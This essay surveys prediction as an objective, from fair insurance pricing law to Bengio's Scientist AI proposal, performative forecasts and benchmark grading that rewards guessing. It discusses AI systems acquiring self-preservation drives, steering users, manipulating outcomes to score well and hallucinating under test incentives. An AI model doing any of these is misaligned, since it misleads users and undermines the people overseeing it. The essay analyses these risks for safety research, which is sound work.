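Huang argues that researchers should weigh fairness against welfare instead of against accuracy. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* describes modelling in which a fall of less than 1% in accuracy reduced an insurer's profit by 3% to more than 4%. Some customers gained and others lost, even where the average effect on customers looked small. Measuring accuracy alone would not show these effects on profit and customers.

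*Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026) modelled the whole pricing process, from expected claims to final prices, using two French car insurance datasets. Making men's and women's prices equal widened the gap between their markups, the amounts by which prices exceed expected costs. An insurer cannot equalise both prices and markups when expected costs differ. For example, if it expects each man to cost 800 and each woman 600, a common price of 750 loses 50 on each man and earns 150 on each woman.

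The final price may also depend on price optimisation, in which an insurer charges more to customers who are unlikely to shop around. Correcting the cost model does not prevent this. The study found that the effects of a ban depended on the market. According to slides from the Actuaries Institute, a ban could benefit both men and women in a competitive market, but fairness rules could leave both worse off under a monopoly.

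Welfare is a better guide than accuracy to how a rule affects people, but calculating it requires more value judgements. Someone has to decide how much a customer's gain counts against an insurer's profit, and whether a dollar matters more to a poor customer. Boonen and colleagues face a similar choice, because their method produces a range of pricing options that do well on accuracy and three kinds of fairness, and improving an option on one measure would worsen it on another. They then need a rule for selecting one.

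Fairness rules may also affect how much insurers invest in prediction. *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* argues that requiring equal impact can lead firms to invest less in their algorithms' learning when mistakes are costly, which is when accuracy matters most. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), Britain's actuarial professional body, called affordability, access and fairness "ultimately matters of public policy rather than actuarial science" in its response to the *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee call for evidence*.

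### Where American law accepts accuracy as a defence

Under ordinary American rate law, accuracy is still a sufficient defence against a claim of unfair discrimination. Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 10-4-403* allows insurers to charge different prices to people with different expected losses if the rates reflect those differences "with reasonable accuracy".

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) added a test for outside data, such as credit scores, and for models that use them. An insurer discriminates unfairly if its data correlate with a protected trait, the result is disproportionately bad for a group defined by that trait, and the harm exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses. Accuracy is still a substantial defence. Prices of 920 and 680 might pass this test, since group A pays 144 more than group B on average but costs the insurer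 400 more.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the rules made under the state's insurance discrimination statute from life insurers to car and health insurers. It covers the use of credit scores and driving monitors, and requires company boards to oversee checks for discrimination. The statute protects nine traits, including sex, religion and disability, but the regulation requires checks only for race.

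Colorado also has not said how insurers should run these checks. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that insurers need not describe any quantitative testing in their annual reports until the state adopts standards for it. The state reissued this waiver in June 2026, five years after the statute passed.

A broader Colorado law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, replacing the state's 2024 AI law. It gives people who receive an adverse decision an explanation and the chance to have a person review it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, insurers that comply with the state's insurance rules will be treated as complying with this law too. The detailed rules were still in draft in October. Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have too little time to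 prepare, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

New York expects insurers to do more than predict risk accurately. In 2024 guidance, its financial regulator told them to check whether outside data or AI systems disproportionately harm a protected group. If they do, the insurer needs a legitimate reason for using them and should look for a less discriminatory alternative. Other states ban particular predictors, however accurate. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts, for example, do not let car insurers base prices on credit history.

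Many states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin from the association of insurance commissioners, which reminds insurers that existing law on unfair discrimination applies to AI. Several were considering further action at the end of 2026:

- Connecticut proposed continuous testing of AI in underwriting and claims, as Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reports.
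- California asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).
- West Virginia's commissioner warned insurers about price optimisation, a decade after regulators in other states, as Rabb (2026), in *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*, notes.

In April 2025, by contrast, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The order does not change state insurance law, but it reduces federal scrutiny of accurate models. At the 2026 workshop, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach described federal AI regulation focused on fairness as effectively moribund.

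### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Systems for car and home insurance are outside this category. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and insurers that use these systems must assess their effect on fundamental rights. An accurate system must therefore still meet the other requirements. The Act does not define which price differences are fair, and European discrimination law still applies, including the ban on pricing by sex.

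These obligations were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and in May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists this agreement among the signs of a wider concern about overregulating AI.

In August 2025, the European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI systems outside the high-risk category, such as those that price car insurance. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and creates no new duties. EIOPA asks insurers to treat customers fairly, make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data, keep people in charge of the systems and monitor their accuracy, with stricter controls where a system could do more harm.

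## Prediction as the objective of a general AI system, since 2019

Unlike an insurance model, which predicts one outcome for one purpose, a general AI system answers questions on almost any subject, and its developers cannot foresee every use of the answers. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could translate and answer questions to some degree, although it was trained only to predict the next word of web text. Predicting text has since become the usual first stage of training for general AI systems. Some researchers and officials want truth or accurate prediction to be the goal of the finished system as well.

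Some proponents of prediction as an objective think a system that only predicts would be safe, meaning that it would not pursue goals of its own and cause serious harm. Others think a system that only tells the truth would be neutral between political opinions. Neither safety nor neutrality guarantees the other, because a forecaster with no goals could still help an insurer charge people by race, and a system with perfectly balanced answers about politics could still help someone build a weapon.

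### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the best-known safety proposal, Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors developed further in 2026. They worry that a model trained to imitate people will also pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that training it to please users will teach it to steer them. They instead propose a Predictor that estimates probabilities and has no goals. Separate software, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the estimates.

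Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, begin by changing the training data. A web page that says the Earth is flat becomes a record that a certain source made this claim on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This corrects a mismatch between what ordinary language models predict and what their users want to know, since an accurate prediction of what people write about a popular myth will often repeat the myth.

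The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating some initial probabilities, called the prior, on the data. Training must never favour a Predictor because of what happens after people read its answers. The Predictor may forecast that a statement would cause a panic, but training does not reward it for causing or preventing one.

In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the surrounding software compares them with preset safety limits before allowing the installation.

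Bengio and colleagues also try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit despite these checks. They group possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most

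C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof is short, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can yet calculate either.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 messages to each. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. In practice, a single misunderstanding of what counts as manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors.

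The proposal is neutral only in a narrow sense. Its prior is meant to be impartial between hypotheses about the world, for instance by favouring those with shorter descriptions, but Bengio and colleagues assume this rather than prove it. They leave people to define harm and decide how much risk is acceptable. The system can record moral claims that people make, such as that torture is wrong, but it is not guaranteed to determine whether those claims are true.

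Researchers have also explored getting useful work from models that only predict, an approach known as conditioning predictive models. A user might describe a situation in which a careful scientist has written a report on some problem, and ask the model to predict the report's text. Because the user chooses the situation, accurate predictions can serve almost any purpose. The user may also find it hard to rule out unwanted explanations of the text, such as that another AI system wrote it.

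### "Truth-seeking" language models

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order on the language models that American federal agencies buy. The order warns that ideological biases can distort the quality and accuracy of AI outputs. It requires models to be "truth-seeking", which means they must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. It also requires "ideological neutrality", which means developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

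According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump's order says the government should hesitate to regulate private models but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas. The White House budget office (OMB) then told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. This guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued instructions for its own contracts.

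Under the guidance, vendors have to supply documents, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, such as the results of tests that compare how a model answers paired political prompts. But OMB doesn't set a test that models must pass, so each agency has to judge what counts as truth-seeking.

That is easy enough when a user asks for the date of a battle, but harder when the user asks for analysis. Suppose economists have ten well-supported findings about the minimum wage, and an answer has room for three. Two models could include different findings and leave readers with opposite impressions without stating anything false. Someone has to decide which findings matter most, much as the hospital in the earlier example had to decide whether to predict costs or illness. A developer cannot avoid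 having a selection rule but can disclose it, so the exception for judgements that users can see is sensible.

The order also takes a side by calling "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies it targets. A defender can reply that a buyer may name the distortions it has encountered, and that both requirements apply to every ideology. But companies that want federal contracts now know which answers the government dislikes. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Under the later guidance, agencies mainly request documents, which reduces that risk, although they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

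### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far this section has treated the truth as something that exists before a system reports it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that the computer scientist John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in a 1956 paper on scoring forecasts, where he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event.

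In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that machine learning predictions don't affect outcomes. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A forecast that nobody sees or uses has no effect, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that every prediction about people is performative. But a popular AI system could influence many of the events its users ask about.

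Suppose such a system publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. A high forecast frightens depositors and makes a run more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse a similar example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The table gives a version with invented numbers.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run once people have read it | Expected Brier loss |
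|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.0400 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.1700 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.1700 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 96% | 0.0400 |

Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% are self-confirming, because each one is correct after people have read it. A self-confirming forecast of p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 95%, and 0.25 at 50%. If developers judge the system only by its accuracy, the 95% forecast, which makes the bank likely to fail, scores as well as the 5% forecast, which makes it likely to survive. Both score better than the 50% forecast, which leaves the outcome uncertain.

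A false forecast can score better still. Publishing 0% reassures depositors a little more and lowers the chance of a run to 4%, so the expected loss is 0.04, less than for the accurate forecast of 5%. The logarithmic score can also favor a false forecast. Suppose the chance of a run rises steadily from 4% to 5% as the published forecast rises from 0% to 5%. Among forecasts low enough to keep depositors calm, the best-scoring one is then just under 3%, although the chance of a run at that forecast is about 4.5%.

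Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in this way in some situations, even when only one forecast is self-confirming. The error is smaller when forecasts have less influence on the outcome. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, if raising the forecast by 10 percentage points never moves the true chance by more than 2, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most 10 percentage points. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. For comparison, two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart.

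The problem arises when developers train or select a system for the accuracy of its published forecasts. Training a system once on old records doesn't reward it for influencing depositors. But companies regularly retrain their models on new data, and earlier forecasts will have influenced some of that data.

### Ways to handle self-confirming forecasts

A different scoring rule is one possible remedy. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in his model of yes-or-no predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules for yes-or-no events that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate. These rules have to penalise the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with them might forecast badly where the penalty is small. They also proved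 that no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero when there are three or more outcomes.

Developers could instead retrain the system repeatedly on what happened after its last forecast, without rewarding it for its influence. In the table, if the system starts at 30%, runs happen 20% of the time, so retraining lowers its forecast until it settles at 5%. If it starts at 70%, it settles at 95%. Perdomo and colleagues call forecasts like these, where retraining settles, performatively stable. The system has no incentive to steer depositors, but whether the bank survives depends on an arbitrary starting forecast.

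Earlier researchers suggested asking an AI system what would happen if nobody read its answer. This removes the incentive to influence events, but the answer may stop being accurate once it is published. For example, if a bank run has a 30% chance of happening when no forecast is published, publishing that figure might lower the chance to 20%.

In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible forecast. When several forecasts would each come true if made, separate software chooses between them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm. This is the most promising of the four remedies because people can see how the choice is made, though they still have to agree on what counts as harm. A calm forecast is best for a sound bank, but if the bank is hiding losses, the same forecast may persuade people to leave their savings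 there until it is too late to withdraw them.

### Accurate models that harm patients

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data their own use produces. In medicine, a model can meet that standard because it has harmed people. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. Doctors there want to give less of it because of the side effects, and decide to keep it for the patients likely to live longest.

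Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones, with these invented chances of surviving six months:

| | Fast-growing tumour | Slow-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 40% | 70% |
| Without radiotherapy | 20% | 68% |

The hospital has always given every patient radiotherapy, so an accurate model trained on its records predicts six-month survival of 40% for patients with fast-growing tumors and 70% for the others. The doctors then stop treating patients whose predicted survival is below 50%. Survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%, which means 20 more deaths within six months for every 100 patients. Withholding radiotherapy from the other group instead would have led to 2 more deaths per 100.

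A common check on such a model is how often it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, the figure rises from 65% to 75% after the change because the harm has widened the gap between the groups. A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that the model had improved.

Checking calibration would reveal the change, since the model still predicts 40% for patients who now have a 20% chance. But if the hospital then retrains the model, the new prediction of 20% will be accurate and will seem to give the doctors an even better reason to withhold treatment.

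A model can also become poorly calibrated because its use helped patients. If doctors give effective drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of these patients will have one, and the predictions will turn out too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then its use either changed no treatment or changed treatment only where this made no difference to patients' risk.

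Their evidence consists of proofs, simulations and a hypothetical case, not observed deaths. The proofs cover a simple setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the same thing could happen with ECMO, a scarce treatment that uses a machine to add oxygen to a patient's blood. If a hospital denies ECMO to everyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, it will not notice when better technology would have saved some of them.

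The most reliable test is to give the model to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such trials but accept that they are not always feasible. They also recommend predicting what would happen to each patient under each treatment. In the example, the useful figures are how much radiotherapy adds for each group, which is 20 points for one and 2 for the other. The hospital could not have learned this from its own records because it had no untreated patients for comparison.

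*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would weaken the feedback but leave less data to learn from, and the loss would grow as more doctors relied on such models.

### How grading rewards guessing

Language models can also say that they don't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays will be right about once in 365 attempts, so it will score higher than a model that never answers. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know".

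Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. If the model is right with probability c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer |
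|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

Choosing the threshold t means judging how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Under a 90% threshold, one mistake cancels out nine correct answers, which may suit questions about drug doses but would be too strict for a pub quiz. Declining to answer can also do harm. If it deprives a person in an emergency of help worth 4 points, the model should answer whenever its expected score is above −4, which lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%.

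Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They recommend stating the threshold in each test question instead, so that one model can learn to follow any threshold. Like Jeffrey's proposal for scientists, this lets each user decide how much certainty to require, but someone else must choose the threshold when the user does not.

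Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. It also publishes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which is equivalent to setting t at 50%.

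Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 67%, in the version of the test used before an October 2026 revision. Its net score was 43, so it answered about 24% wrongly, which is nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, so a low rate does not show that a model knows much. A hospital and a quiz company could reasonably rank the same models differently.

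### What an objective should specify

The instruction to "predict as accurately as possible" is too incomplete for anyone to judge whether a system has followed it. The table shows what a more complete objective might include for a hospital programme that gives some patients extra nursing care.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Number of active chronic conditions in one year, with costs predicted separately |
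| Population | All registered patients, including those without insurance |
| Permitted information | Diagnoses and test results, but not past spending |
| Scoring rule | Squared error, with results for the sickest tenth reported separately |
| Intended use | Choosing whom to invite to the programme, but not setting premiums |
| Expected effects | Invited patients should become less ill than predicted |

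The last two items are the easiest to leave out, because developers can train and test a model without them. But a nurse could use a forecast of illness to find patients, while an insurer could use the same forecast to avoid them. Stating the expected effects also helps the hospital decide what to monitor. If invited patients are healthier than predicted, the programme may be working. Before retraining the model, the hospital should compare them with similar patients who were not invited.

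Nobody could fill in such a table for every question a general AI system might answer, but its developers can set defaults. For example, the system could report probabilities where it can, say when its evidence comes from a limited population, and answer factual questions only above a stated level of confidence. Businesses that build the system into their own products could change these defaults for their uses and record why. A medical service might choose a higher confidence threshold than a search engine, and an outside auditor could check whether the service follows it.

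Developers should also separate predictions from decisions as far as possible. The hospital's model could report each patient's expected illness and the expected benefit of extra care, while a named committee decides how to weigh the two. The publisher of the bank-run forecast cannot fully separate prediction from decision, because publishing a forecast has consequences of its own. The system can estimate the consequences of publishing each possible forecast, or none, and a person can take responsibility for the choice.

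### The case against distorting predictions

Developers who adjust predictions to produce good effects may impose one judgement about acceptable risk on everyone, without anyone being able to see it. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of flooding a town, but the weather service announces 30% because it wants more people to leave. Families in low-lying homes, who should leave at anything above 5%, would have been right to leave at 10%. But a hospital that should move its frail patients only if the chance is above 20% now moves them for no good reason.

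The trick also stops working once people discover it. If they learn that the service triples its figures, they will divide by three and treat an honest warning of 30% as 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues argue more generally that if a reported probability can be far from the true one, its users cannot draw any useful conclusion from it.

The same objection applies to distortions with fairer aims. A developer who thinks a group of patients deserves more care could secretly raise their predicted level of illness. This might help them get into the programme, but a doctor using the same predictions could choose the wrong treatment for them. Giving the group extra weight when allocating places would achieve the same aim without misleading the doctor, and people could dispute the weight.

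Choosing between self-confirming forecasts is different from distorting a forecast. If the system publishes a 5% chance of a run on the bank, the chance really will be 5%. The publisher can still mislead people by hiding why it chose that number, so depositors should know that a forecast of 95% would also have been accurate. The publisher would first have to check how that disclosure would affect the bank, because telling depositors how easily a run could start may make one more likely.
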